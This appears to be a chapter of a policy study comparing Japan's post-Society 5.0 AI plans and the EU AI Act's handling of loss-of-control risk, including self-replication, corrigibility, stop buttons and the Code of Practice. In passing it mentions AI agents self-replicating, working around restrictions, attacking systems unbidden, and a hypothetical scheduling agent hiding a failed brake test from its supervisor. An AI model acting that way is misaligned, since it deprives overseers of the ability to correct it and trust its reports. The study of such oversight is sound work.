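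The "Society 5.0" label has faded further in AI policy. The cabinet adopted the *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (Government of Japan, 2025) on 23 December 2025 and replaced it with *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (Government of Japan, 2026) on 14 July 2026. The label does not appear in the English text of either plan, or in the Japanese draft of the second plan that officials put before the government's AI headquarters. In both plans, however, the government commits to realising the human-centred principles of 2019, whose purpose was to achieve Society 5.0, and the guidelines for business still name Society 5.0 as Japan's aim.

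### What took its place

The new slogan is "the most AI-friendly country in the world". The Japanese wording is more practical and means the easiest country in which to develop and use AI. A second slogan is "Trustworthy AI". In the first plan, the government argues that Japanese society has long cultivated a trustworthiness that the world admires, and that Japan can reproduce this quality in AI and sell it. Trustworthiness is therefore both a property of safe systems and a trade advantage. Seeking a trade advantage gives Japan a reason to test its products, but little reason to discuss failures that buyers haven't asked about.

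The case for all this is mainly demographic and economic. Cabinet Office slides from July 2026 show that outside Tokyo the working-age population has fallen by about a fifth, or 15 million people, in thirty years. Business investment has stayed at 80 to 90 trillion yen a year, and real wages per head have risen by about 3 per cent, compared with about 50 per cent in the United States. Officials offer AI as an answer to each problem. They cite an estimate that robots, self-driving vehicles and AI could save the working time of about 12 million people. Population decline was already an argument for Society 5.0 in 2015, and it remains an argument for AI now that the Society 5.0 name has fallen out of use.

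The design of Society 5.0 also survives in the government's second plan, which emphasises two kinds of AI. "Vertical AI" is specialised for one industry or public service and collects each workplace's experience as data. "Physical AI" then carries out "AI-based judgments in the real world through machines and equipment". Together they form the loop that the Cabinet Office drew for Society 5.0, and they raise the same question of who can overrule the machine.

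Much of the new vocabulary matches the governing party's. The Liberal Democratic Party's *AI White Paper 2.0* (2026) opens by observing that AI is changing from a tool into an actor that carries out tasks. The Japanese summary, *AIホワイトペーパー2.0* (2026), proposes a new national goal of turning Japan into an "AI-driven nation" by redesigning industry, government, daily life and security on the assumption that AI exists. It quotes Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, who told the party that developments so far are only the prologue to an enormous transformation.

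In the full Japanese text, dated 19 May 2026, the party recommends three changes of thinking: from "sovereign AI" to "AI sovereignty", from asking what AI can be used for to asking what only humans can do, and from arguing about how strict regulation should be to the "design of trust". The cabinet's plan followed two months later, with "AI transformation" in its subtitle and AI sovereignty among its aims. MLex's *Japan adopts second AI Basic Plan, targets agentic AI and sovereignty* (2026) explains this sovereignty as avoiding dependence on particular vendors or countries. The order of publication suggests the party influenced the government, although the same officials and experts may have advised both.

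The "AI-driven nation" is an official vision without a number, and it gives Japanese officials a promised future after the end of Society 5.0. It has the features that Bareis and Katzenbach found in national AI strategies, since the party holds that the nation's rise or decline depends on how quickly, widely and safely it completes the change.

### Concern about frontier AI arrives from abroad

Japan chaired the G7 in 2023 and started the Hiroshima AI Process, a negotiation on rules for advanced AI, at the Hiroshima summit in May. On 30 October, the G7 leaders published a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop such systems. The code's first action is for developers to identify and reduce risks throughout a system's life. The risks it lists for attention include those of models "making copies of themselves or 'self-replicating' or training other models". A model that had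 copied itself to other computers would be hard to switch off, so this passage concerns control in the sense of people's ability to correct a system.

The sixth basic plan was then only in its third year, so the government could sponsor the code's sentence mentioning self-replication without giving up Society 5.0. Like the controllability principle of 2017, the code shows that Society 5.0 allowed some attention to the danger, but not that it helped bring it about. The phrase about self-replication had appeared three months earlier in the voluntary commitments that the White House obtained from seven American AI companies, so the wording probably came from the United States. Because the G7 governments negotiated in private, outsiders cannot tell whether Japanese officials asked for the sentence or merely accepted it.

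Japan set up its AI Safety Institute (AISI) in February 2024, three months after Britain and the United States announced theirs. AISI evaluates the technical side of AI models and helps write standards and guidelines. The timing again suggests that Japan was responding to an international movement more than to Society 5.0.

In May 2025 the Diet, Japan's parliament, passed the AI Promotion Act, which is mainly about encouraging AI research and use. It created an AI headquarters made up of the whole cabinet under the prime minister, and it requires the government to write a basic plan. Article 13 provides for guidelines. Article 16 requires the government to study developments in AI, analyse cases in which improper development or use has infringed people's rights, and offer guidance and advice. The law sets no penalties for developers or users. Article 16 fits a deepfake or a leak of personal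 data, where a victim can point to an infringed right, much better than it fits a model that has learned to evade its testers, where there may be no victim yet.

The headquarters issued the guidelines under Article 13 on 19 December 2025, four days before the first basic plan. The guidelines' account of human-centricity omits the correction sense.

By the end of 2025, Japan had sponsored an international code that mentions self-replicating models, but its own first plan described much milder risks. The technical risks in the plan are misjudgements, hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and inappropriate outputs. In it, the government cites the Hiroshima AI Process as proof of Japan's leadership and as a way to gain further influence, but does not repeat the code's list of dangers. Wright found the same pursuit of influence behind the earlier principles. Officials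 also write in the plan that they want to identify risks promptly and make AI trustworthy "to dispel public anxiety". If the crowding-out view is right, a government committed to a future with AI would be expected to talk about risk in this way.

### What changed between December and July

Seven months later the government described the risks in more serious terms.

| Subject | First plan, December 2025 | Second plan, July 2026 |
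|---|---|---|
| Technical risks | Misjudgements, hallucinations, inappropriate outputs | Large-scale failures caused by chains of malfunctions |
| Social risks | Bias, crime, dependence, privacy, intellectual property, the environment, disinformation | Blurred responsibility, effects on employment |
| Security risks | Cyberattacks | Autonomous cyberattacks |
| Technical response | Stronger evaluation by AISI | Control functions built into the design of models, with standards and tests |
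| AI Promotion Act | Apply it | Apply it and keep reviewing it |
| Principles of 2019 | Realise them | Realise them and re-examine them |

The government's stated reason is that AI agents had spread quickly and AI was turning from a tool that supports work into "an entity capable of undertaking decision-making and execution". With this wording, Japanese officials had a term by July 2026 for a system that resists them, which answers the objection that officials who see AI as a tool lack one. Whether they used it to describe such a system depends on how one reads each of the new risks.

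**Chains of malfunctions** come closest to loss of control. Suppose a shop's purchasing agent misreads a price and cancels its orders. A supplier's agent treats this as a fall in demand and halts production, and a haulier's agent sends the lorries elsewhere. Each agent would still stop if ordered to, but the damage might spread before anyone worked out which one to stop. On Stix and colleagues' scale, this could begin as a deviation and become a bounded loss of control. But the phrase also describes an ordinary computer failure that spreads from one bank to another, and the government does not ask whether people could interrupt the chain.

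**Blurred responsibility** is about who must answer for harm caused by AI. The government promises to keep examining how to divide liability for that harm. Courts need clear liability rules, and companies that expect to pay damages will be more careful, but even complete rules would not ensure that anyone can stop an AI system.

**Autonomous cyberattacks** are harder to classify. In its opening chapter, the government describes agents that find a weakness, then build, execute and revise an attack by themselves. The description mentions no human attacker, so it could cover an agent that breaks into a system nobody told it to enter. Anthropic's Claude models did something similar on a small scale. The specific measures are narrower and address misuse by attackers who "maliciously use AI". The main remedy is to use AI to find the weaknesses first. This would protect a server whether or not a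 person directed the attack, but it would not correct an agent that attacks without being told to.

The government wants technical standards that build "control functions and related mechanisms" into AI models, and tests based on those standards, but it does not define the functions. They could include a reliable way to stop a model or change its goal, as in Hori's 2016 definition of controllability. In two other passages, the government seems to mean something more modest. One lists "technical controls such as guardrails", which usually means filters on what a model may say or do. The other assigns three ministries to support the development of "AI control functions" as part of the response to disinformation, alongside tools that recognise AI-generated content. What the functions include will therefore depend largely on who writes the standards.

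"AI creating AI" appears among the achievements, between AI's new "eyes and ears" and its use in robots. The Japanese draft explains the phrase as AI coding coming into practical use. The officials may have meant only programs that write code under an engineer's supervision, which are much less alarming than a model that trains its own successor. But the G7 code listed models that train other models as a risk in 2023, and in 2026 the Japanese government reported a related ability as progress without attaching any risk or measure to it.

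Neither the English text nor the Japanese draft mentions loss of control or misalignment. If anything, the English wording suggests more concern, since it has "highly capable frontier AI" where the Japanese has only "high-performance AI". The translators seem to have made this change mechanically, because the English version of a measure on computer chip research refers to "highly capable frontier AI semiconductors". A reader who counts the word "frontier" in the English version would overestimate how far Japanese officials have adopted the vocabulary of AI safety.

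The draft can also be used to test whether drafters weakened passages on control, as the crowding-out view predicts. Every reference to control in the Japanese draft has a counterpart in the adopted English text, although two references to deepfakes do not. Nobody seems to have removed a safeguard at this last stage, but earlier drafts might show something else.

### People's part in the second plan

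The government discusses human control mostly as a matter of character and skill. It wants people to keep "responsibility for decision-making" and to develop "human agency", which it defines as the capacity to be accountable for decisions. A footnote lists the components of this agency, including the ability to set goals, critical thinking and a sense of self-worth. All of this concerns the decision sense of "human-centred", not the correction sense.

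The plan to re-examine the 2019 principles appears under the same heading, "Raising people skills and humanness", rather than in the chapter on AI governance. Officials want to work out how people should engage with AI and which judgements people should be responsible for. A council that reconsidered the stop button might decide differently from the 2019 council, because it would know of agents that work around restrictions. But the heading suggests that the review will be about education and the value of human work, unless someone raises the stop button.

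Two of the plan's four principles make it harder to add a firm safeguard. Under one, everyone should "try first" and not be bound by a belief that they must never be wrong. Under the other, which restates agile governance, the state should act in the spirit of a "perpetual beta", a product released unfinished and then continually improved. Both are sensible responses to a cautious bureaucracy that has been slow to adopt AI, but the plan makes no exception for irreversible mistakes.

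### Staff and money

In a December 2025 plan, the government promised to roughly double AISI's staff immediately. It named Britain's institute, which has about 200 staff and had an initial budget of about £100 million (20 billion yen), as the benchmark, but did not set 200 as AISI's target or give AISI's current headcount. In the second plan, the government promises to recruit more technical experts but gives no number.

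AISI's tasks became more specific in July 2026. AISI is to write safety guidelines that cover AI agents, collect incident reports and evaluate frontier models "from the perspective of deterring events that threaten national security". That phrase could cover a model that escapes its operators, but the only ability officials name for evaluation is skill in cyberattack and defence. They also promise a mechanism to connect AISI's results to rules and guidelines. The mechanism could matter more than extra staff, because a test has little effect if a ministry may ignore the result.

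Neither plan contains a budget for AI governance, so an exact comparison with spending on development is impossible. The scale of the difference is still clear. A footnote in the Japanese draft gives the public and private investment that officials expect by the end of fiscal 2040:

| Purpose | Expected investment (trillion yen) |
|---|---|
| Vertical AI | 23.1 |
| Physical AI, especially robots | 10.5 |
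| Semiconductors for "physical intelligent systems" | 68.0 |

If these sums do not overlap, they come to about 102 trillion yen. If Japan gave AISI 20 billion yen, the full British benchmark, in each of the fifteen fiscal years from 2026 to 2040, the total would be 0.3 trillion yen, or about 0.3 per cent of the expected investment. This ratio alone does not prove neglect, because a chip factory costs far more than a team of testers and much of the investment would be private. The lack of any published figure for governance is stronger evidence, since the government was willing to publish a forecast for robots fourteen years ahead. The Seventh Basic Plan similarly sets a target for the share of Japanese scientific papers that concern AI but has no indicator for AI safety.

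### The news of November 2026

In November 2026 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi attended an international meeting on AI safety in France. Ziegler (2026), in *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu* ("Japan's prime minister calls for more AI safety but does not agree to international rules"), reports that she urged closer cooperation but did not sign the final document. This is consistent with the principles she was due to present to the G7 in 2016 and with the Hiroshima code, both of which were voluntary.

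At home, *Japan Govt Panel Kicks Off Talks on AI Liability* (2026) came out on 24 November, *Japan to Declare Aim to Become AI Nation after U.S., China* (2026) on the 25th, and *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026) on the 27th. Penalties would be a clear departure from the existing law, which has relied on guidance and advice.

How much penalties would reduce the risk of loss of control depends on which duty they enforce. A fine for hiding a serious incident from AISI, or for releasing an agent that its operator cannot stop, would address that risk directly, while a fine for harmful deepfakes would not reduce it. The government was preparing to make its AI law stricter when it was about to declare itself the next AI nation, so ambition and regulation can grow together.

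### Whether the two movements are connected

Neither of the two AI plans mentioned Society 5.0, yet the account of risk changed a great deal between them, so the label's absence cannot explain the change. The technology is a more likely cause. According to Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*, a June 2026 story based on Jiji Press, officials wrote the draft's warnings about cyberattack with advanced models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos in mind. An American model had alarmed them, and American commitments also seem to have supplied the wording about self-replication in 2023.

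Both events support the view that labels matter little, since the impetus for them came from abroad. The evidence that Society 5.0 crowded out concern about loss of control is weaker. If the vision had been the main obstacle, the plans should have begun to address loss of control once the vision disappeared, but they have not.

Society 5.0 can still shape policy after its name has faded, because the loop between data and machines, the 2019 principles and the promise of a transformed society all remain. Lock-in would produce this result, since ministries and companies do not cancel ten years of projects when the cabinet changes its terminology. But if an "AI-driven nation" crowds out concern about frontier AI risk as effectively as Society 5.0 did, then the number and the name contribute little, and the national commitment to adopt AI quickly is what matters. Governments without any numbered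 vision have made that commitment too.

The evidence gives only modest support to the opposing view that human-centred visions leave room for the concern. Officials still appeal to human dignity and the 2019 principles, which they have agreed to revisit. But the new technical risks appear in the chapter on governance and trustworthiness, and the government justifies its response by citing the spread of AI agents and national security. The human-centred passages are about jobs, schools, accountability and dependence on AI.

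Japan's position in the industry may explain its policy better than any of these factors. The companies that build the leading frontier models are mostly American and Chinese. In its second plan, the government admits that by 2025 Japan had fallen further behind faster-growing countries in private investment and in the use of AI. Japan has few frontier developers to inspect. It can hardly order a company in California to change how it trains a model, and it may fear that strict rules would keep foreign models out. It chose instruments that suit this position, namely diplomacy, evaluation of finished models and defence against their misuse. Officials may also have concluded, as many experts have, that cyberattacks by AI are already happening while loss of control is uncertain.

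This explanation works well for rules about training but less well for rules about use, because an agent can escape its operator's control wherever people run it. The Japanese government has given 180,000 of its employees access to generative AI through a system called GENAI, and it plans to add agents. The Digital Agency and other ministries are writing the rules for agents in public offices. Even without a frontier developer of its own, Japan could use these rules to require that an official be able to stop any agent and receive records of its actions that have not passed through the agent first.

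## Industry 5.0 and the European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains a warning about losing control of AI, and a 2025 code of practice calls for the makers of the most capable models to assess that risk. The EU is therefore a useful test of whether Industry 5.0 made room for this concern or crowded it out. The vision's supporters should have backed these provisions in the first case and opposed them in the second, but they are hard to find on either side.

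### The order of events

The EU had a policy of human-centred AI before it had Industry 5.0, and a different part of the Commission ran it.

| Date | Document | Who was responsible |
|---|---|---|
| April 2019 | Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI | Independent expert group working with the Commission's digital department |
| February 2020 | White Paper on AI | Digital department |
| January 2021 | Industry 5.0 brief | Research department |
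| April 2021 | Proposal for the AI Act | Digital department |
| January 2022 | *Industry 5.0, a transformative vision for Europe* | Independent expert group advising on research policy |
| July 2024 | Publication of the AI Act | European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments |

In the European Commission's Industry 5.0 brief, Breque and her colleagues in the research department treated AI policy as already in place, citing the White Paper as evidence that the EU had taken a human-centric approach. They wrote that the policy responses to digital technology, climate change and the pandemic were "precisely what drives our concept of Industry 5.0 forward", so by their own account AI policy influenced Industry 5.0. They planned to contact other departments about areas outside their remit, such as social policy, education, taxation and energy, but did not mention AI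 regulation among them. The only regulatory task they gave themselves was to look for rules that hindered innovation.

The proposal for the AI Act came only three months after the brief, which left little time for influence. The Act's recitals, the opening paragraphs that give reasons for an EU law and guide its interpretation, also point to older sources. In recital 6, which appears in Mishcon de Reya's *EU AI Act & UK AI Principles Navigator*, lawmakers call for AI to be "a human-centric technology" and a tool for people. Recital 7 lists the texts that the rules for high-risk AI should respect or take into account. The list includes the 2019 ethics guidelines but not Industry 5.0. Recital 47, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 47*, does mention factories, but as a matter of product safety, with autonomous robots in manufacturing as an example.

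Some people worked on both AI ethics and Industry 5.0. Andrea Renda, the first-named author of the 2022 Industry 5.0 brief, had been a member of the group that wrote the ethics guidelines. Catelijne Muller, whose 2017 opinion for the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC) asked that people keep control of machines at all times, had also been a member. Ideas about human control could have passed from AI ethics into Industry 5.0 through such people. The dates make influence in the other direction less likely.

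Commission departments comment on one another's drafts, so the research department may have suggested changes to the AI Act that left no public trace. But in October 2024, less than three months after the Act entered into force, the EESC recommended updating it and other EU policies to include the principles of Industry 5.0, so the EESC evidently did not think they were already there. The Commission's claim to have built elements of Industry 5.0 into the "European approach to AI" looks more like relabelling, because EU AI policy had used the terms "trustworthy" and "human-centric" since 2019.

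### Where Industry 5.0 did have an effect

The vision's clearest effect has been on research funding. A 2025 call for proposals under Horizon Europe, the European Commission's *System innovation experimentation for Industry 5.0 (IA)*, invited applicants to run experiments of about three years with regional industries to find ways of attracting skilled staff, turning companies into "learning organisations" and speeding up the use of clean technology. AI appears in the call mainly as a tool to help planners anticipate changes in skills and supply chains. Slides from the Commission's research department describe other projects, including AI REDGIO 5.0, which helps small manufacturers run AI on their own equipment, and SEISMEC, which aims to give skilled workers more power over workplace technology. Neither the call nor the project descriptions mention testing whether people can stop or correct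 an AI system.

The Community of Practice 5.0, the Commission's network for spreading the vision, has a similar focus. When it had about 240 members, small and medium-sized firms made up 27 per cent, universities 23 per cent and large companies only 4 per cent, according to the same slides. This membership makes sense for improving factories, but the companies that train frontier models are large, and few are European. At their first plenary meeting in 2024, members discussed human-centricity, skills and competitiveness. The Commission has since published members' recommendations for expanding the network and a study that tested indicators of Industry 5.0 in car-making and energy-intensive industries.

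A July 2024 roadmap from the research department recommended including human-centricity in certificates and technical standards, which could have brought Industry 5.0 closer to AI regulation. Under the AI Act, a company that follows an officially recognised standard can presume that it meets the corresponding legal requirement. A standard for factory AI could, for example, require that safety warnings reach workers without passing through the AI system. But the roadmap's examples of human-centric results were safety, well-being, training and learning, so standards bodies would have had to add a test of control themselves.

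The research department also wanted to bring Industry 5.0 into new EU initiatives in 2025. The two main AI initiatives that year were the AI Continent Action Plan in April, which was mostly about computing power, data, skills and simpler rules, and the Apply AI Strategy in October, which was mostly about getting European industries and public services to use AI. Neither is on the list of policies that include elements of Industry 5.0 on the department's web page about the vision. The only AI entry there is the broader "European approach to AI", listed along with skills, environmental and industrial policy. The EU also had an obvious motive for both initiatives that did not depend on Industry 5.0, which was to catch up with the United States and China.

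### What unions and the Committee wanted

Trade unions took up Industry 5.0 because they thought EU lawmakers had neglected workers. industriAll Europe's *Industry 5.0 Why should workers care*, a position paper from May 2024, describes the vision as a framework for aligning industrial policy with the federation's social demands. Its central principle is "human-in-command", which the federation wants applied to every use of digital technology at work.

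The federation sees the main danger as employers using machines to control people. Algorithms could set the pace of work, monitor staff and issue instructions that leave them no discretion. Companies could also abuse the language of human-centricity by offering wellness programmes while pay stays low and jobs remain insecure. An employer could do all this with AI that follows instructions perfectly, so these concerns belong to the welfare and rights senses of "human-centred".

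One of the federation's demands would still help with loss of control. The federation wants workers and their representatives to assess a technology before the company introduces it, with enough time, full information and outside experts of their own choice. In the imaginary factory with the scheduling agent, such an expert might have asked how a failed brake test would reach the supervisor, and discovered that the agent could leave it out. The workers operate the press, so they would have had a strong interest in the answer. The federation's stated aim is fair technological change, but the assessment would also provide a check that neither the agent nor the employer controls.

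The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC) has similar concerns. In its 2024 opinion, it warned about "datafication", meaning complete reliance on data and algorithms to control production, mainly because this could diminish the creative contribution of human skill. The committee adopted the opinion on its own initiative on 23 October 2024, according to its *L'industrie 5.0* (2024). The page for the Commission's reply, the EESC's *CCMI/230 Follow-up from the Commission*, lists the research department as responsible, so the recommendation to update the AI Act went to a department that did not run AI policy.

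IndustriAll Europe's *From Industry 4.0 to Industry 5.0* (2024), the federation's first reaction to the vision, warned that Industry 5.0 was "at risk of remaining an academic concept" unless companies changed how they were governed. Unions could use the vision to support demands they already had, but it gave them no new legal rights.

### How loss of control entered the Act

The Commission's 2021 proposal regulated AI according to its use. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* (Kutterer, 2024) explains that the proposal prohibited uses with unacceptable risks and set strict rules for high-risk ones. This scheme works well for a recruitment program but not for a general-purpose model, because the same model may write software for one customer and give medical advice to another.

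*Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) reports that ChatGPT's release in November 2022 caught European policymakers off guard and led them to add a separate set of rules for general-purpose AI. National governments had, however, already included some provisions on general-purpose AI in the Council's position. The Council adopted that position in December 2022 and the Parliament confirmed its own in June 2023, according to *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024).

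The Parliament went further than the Council by adding duties for providers of "foundation models", the large models on which companies build other products (CMS Law-Now, *AI Act*, 2023). Article 28b of its text would have required providers to design these models for appropriate levels of several qualities, including "corrigibility", a term from AI safety research for how readily a system accepts correction by people. This is almost exactly the correction sense of "human-centred", and the Parliament proposed it months before governments issued international statements on frontier AI. The final duties for model providers do not mention corrigibility.

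In October 2023, *An EU AI Act that works for people and society* (2023), from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, urged lawmakers to adopt the Parliament's Article 28b in full and strengthen it. It also called for developers to notify regulators when they began large training runs and to disclose the computing power and abilities involved. *The EU AI Act needs a definition of high-risk foundation models*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website popular with people worried about global catastrophes, argued instead that the draft would destroy European start-ups and that lawmakers should single out the dangerous models. Lawmakers later created a separate tier for the most capable models, although this does not show that the post influenced them.

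Spain, which chaired the Council in the second half of 2023, proposed stricter duties for more powerful models. In November France, Germany and Italy objected. In a joint paper, they supported "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", according to *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (Reuters in the Inquirer, 2023). Companies would have published technical information about their models, including intended uses and the results of bias studies. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) attributed the change of position to pressure from the three countries' own AI companies. The Commission then offered a compromise that kept the tiers but weakened the rules. At a German press briefing on 7 December, an expert expected one set of rules for all foundation models and another for those with "systemic risk" (Science Media Center, *Transkript AI Act SMC Press Briefing*,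 2023). Negotiators reached a political agreement the next day.

The warning about control is in recital 110, which the European Commission reproduces on its *Recital 110* page. Lawmakers attribute the warning to "international approaches", and its wording shows which ones they meant.

| Risk in recital 110 | Earlier text with almost the same wording |
|---|---|
| "Unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" | Bletchley Declaration, 1–2 November 2023 |
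| Easier access to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | G7 Hiroshima code, 30 October 2023 |
| AI that finds and exploits weaknesses in computer systems | G7 Hiroshima code |
| AI that controls physical systems and interferes with critical infrastructure | G7 Hiroshima code |
| Models that copy themselves or train other models | G7 Hiroshima code |

The first phrase matches word for word *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which came out of a meeting in Britain. The rest closely follows the G7 code, including an apparent mistake. In the copy from the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, a comma seems to be missing after "design" in the phrase "weapons development, design acquisition, or use", and the same comma is missing from the EU law.

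Drafters could not have copied these words before the end of October 2023, so the warning must have entered the Act in the last weeks of negotiations or in the drafting that followed. The talks were private, and it is not clear who suggested the warning. But the ideas came from governments' discussions with one another about frontier AI and, for self-replication, probably from the earlier American commitments.

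France, Germany and Italy took part in the Bletchley summit less than three weeks before news of their joint paper emerged. By taking part, they publicly accepted that advanced AI might raise problems of control, but they opposed binding rules for the models concerned. According to Agence Europe's *France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules on foundation models*, they wanted self-regulation in line with the principles of the Hiroshima process, though much of the Hiroshima code's list of risks also appears in a recital of the binding AI Act.

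If the crowding-out view were right, defenders of the vision would have resisted. Resistance was strong, but the reported motive was to protect national AI companies, and a vision of worker-friendly factories does little to support that aim. The history fits much better with the view that labels matter little, because a new product and foreign discussions introduced a concern that the Industry 5.0 brief had not covered. Japan had chaired the negotiations on the Hiroshima code while Society 5.0 was its official aim, so a government with its own numbered vision helped supply wording for the AI Act, but neither vision seems to have played any part in the exchange.

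### What model providers have to do

The Act requires providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" to assess and reduce systemic risks, but does not itself impose a duty to prevent loss of control. Recital 110 helps explain what systemic risks are. The duty to assess and reduce them has four parts: deciding which risks count as systemic, deciding which models are covered, assessing the risks and acting on the results.

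Under the AI Act, a systemic risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models and have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' wide reach or through harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread widely through the products built on a model. The International Bar Association's *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act* calls this definition somewhat tautological. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that lawmakers turned the uncertainty about AI into a flexible legal category instead of resolving it.

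That flexibility lets regulators include loss of control, but it also makes the risk easy to leave out. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) sorted the systemic risks mentioned in the Act into four categories for its participants: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democracy, threats to public health and safety (including weapons), and harmful bias. None of the four categories mentions loss of control, although recital 110 does.

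**The threshold.** The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses systemic risk, if its developers used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. Engineers often estimate this number as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values in a model) times the number of tokens (the fragments of text in its training data). A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would need about

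6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ operations,

which is just below the line. With 20 trillion tokens it would need 1.2 × 10²⁵ and be above it. The extra text would not make the second model much harder to control than the first. The threshold is a convenient stand-in for ability, because a company knows how much computing power it has used before anyone has tested the model. The Commission can also designate models below the line.

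The threshold has two weaknesses. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) points out that these provisions cover models, not AI systems in general. But Stix and colleagues stress that whether people can control an AI agent depends partly on the tools and permissions added to the model. Lawmakers recognised this in recital 110, which lists autonomy and access to tools among the factors that affect risk. The rules also cover only models with general abilities. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that ESM3, a specialised biological model that might help people develop weapons, seems to fall outside them partly for this reason.

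Providers must evaluate their models, especially before first putting them on the market. Under recital 114 (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 114*), this includes adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model behave badly. Providers must also reduce the risks they find, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies that breach them up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

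The reporting duty would miss many early warnings because the Act defines a serious incident by the harm it causes, such as a death or the disruption of critical infrastructure. Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police probably caused too little harm to qualify, although similar unintended behaviour could be dangerous elsewhere.

The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, covers loss of control under its own heading. Independent experts wrote it for the Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models. Yoshua Bengio, who leads the International AI Safety Report, was one of the chairs of the drafting groups. Companies that sign the safety chapter must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The drafters defined loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct,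 modify or shut down a model. They listed misalignment, deception, self-replication and resistance to goal changes among its possible sources.

Under the code, a company first works out how each risk could lead to harm, then tests the model for relevant abilities and tendencies. It compares the results with limits it set in advance, adds safeguards if necessary, and should go ahead only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable. It reports all this to the AI Office. The process answers one criticism of Japan's agile governance, because developers have to consider irreversible harm before release. But the company still sets its own limits, and nobody has a well-established way to measure the chance that a model will escape control.

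The code is voluntary, and most leading developers signed it in 2025, but Meta refused. A company that does not sign must still meet the duties in the Act and show the AI Office how it does so. It could argue that its model poses no significant risk of loss of control, and the AI Office would have to rely on a recital and a broad definition in response. EU law therefore covers loss of control less firmly than the code alone suggests, but more firmly than law in Japan, where no developer faces a fine for failing to assess that risk.

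### Human oversight is a separate duty

The Act also requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. This requirement has a different origin from the rules on loss of control and applies to different companies, though the two are easily confused.

| | Human oversight | Duties on systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| What they cover | AI systems in high-risk uses, such as recruitment or safety equipment | The most capable general-purpose models |
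| Who must act | The system's maker and the organisation that uses it | The model's provider |
| What they demand | A person can understand, override and stop the system | The provider assesses and reduces large-scale risks |
| Main origin | Ethics guidelines of 2019 and proposal of 2021 | Negotiations and international texts of 2023 |
| Start date | December 2027 or August 2028 | August 2025 |

Under Article 14, a person overseeing a high-risk system must be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. The idea goes back to the expert group's 2019 ethics guidelines, which included a stop button in a list of questions for developers. Japan's council left this safeguard out of its principles that same year.

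The guidelines are the best European evidence that human-centred policy leaves room for concern about control. They start from human dignity and autonomy and require that people be able to stop an AI system. However, they did not draw on a numbered vision and came nearly two years before the Industry 5.0 brief. The important step was turning "human-centric" into specific questions for engineers.

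A stop button would not have been enough in the imaginary factory, because the supervisor had no reason to use it. The duties on systemic risk might have helped earlier, if the provider had tested the underlying model for deception and corrected it before selling the model. Such tests could still miss the problem, because the provider would not know how this factory's equipment reported faults. The factory would need the stop button, the systemic-risk duties and a direct report from the press.

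### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In July 2026 the EU made its first substantive amendment to the AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Lawmakers said they amended the Act because technical standards were late, some countries had not yet set up the necessary authorities, and compliance was costing companies more than expected.

The main delay affects high-risk systems. The rules for sensitive uses such as education, credit and law enforcement will start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists AI in employment in the same group. The rules for AI in regulated products will start on 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027. The stop button is part of these high-risk rules, so it is delayed too. Systems already on the market before the rules start can stay on sale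 without meeting the requirements unless their design changes significantly.

Pearce, of the law firm K&L Gates, observes that the rules for general-purpose models stayed on schedule. Lawmakers also strengthened the AI Office. With some exceptions, it will supervise both an AI system and its underlying model when they come from the same company or corporate group. This partly closes the gap between models and systems, since an agent and its model often have the same maker. In a recital, lawmakers urged the Commission to give the office enough permanent staff with technical expertise, but did not specify a number. They also noted that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and removed the Commission's power to approve them by a formal legal act.

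Three of the changes affect matters close to Industry 5.0:

- **Understanding AI.** The Act had required companies to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. They now only have to take measures to support this, and need not guarantee any particular level of knowledge. Breque and her colleagues had called a basic understanding of AI "a first requirement" for people to remain in control of it.
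- **Machinery.** Most of the Act's high-risk rules will no longer apply directly to AI in industrial machines. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.
- **Safety components.** Lawmakers clarified that AI meant only to optimise performance or automate work does not have a safety function. A component can still count as a safety component if its failure would endanger people. The maker of the factory's scheduling agent could argue that it had sold planning software, not a part of the press.

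Industry 5.0 seems to have had little influence on AI regulation. Its supporters cared most about workplaces, machinery and skills, and lawmakers delayed, moved or softened the rules on all three. Lawmakers left intact the duties that cover loss of control, which hardly featured in the Industry 5.0 vision. This does not mean that they thought loss of control more urgent, because companies already had a code of practice for general-purpose models, while the standards for high-risk systems were unfinished. Lawmakers promised that the new machinery rules would protect people as well as the old ones did, but the Commission still has to write them.

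## Other countries with and without a numbered vision

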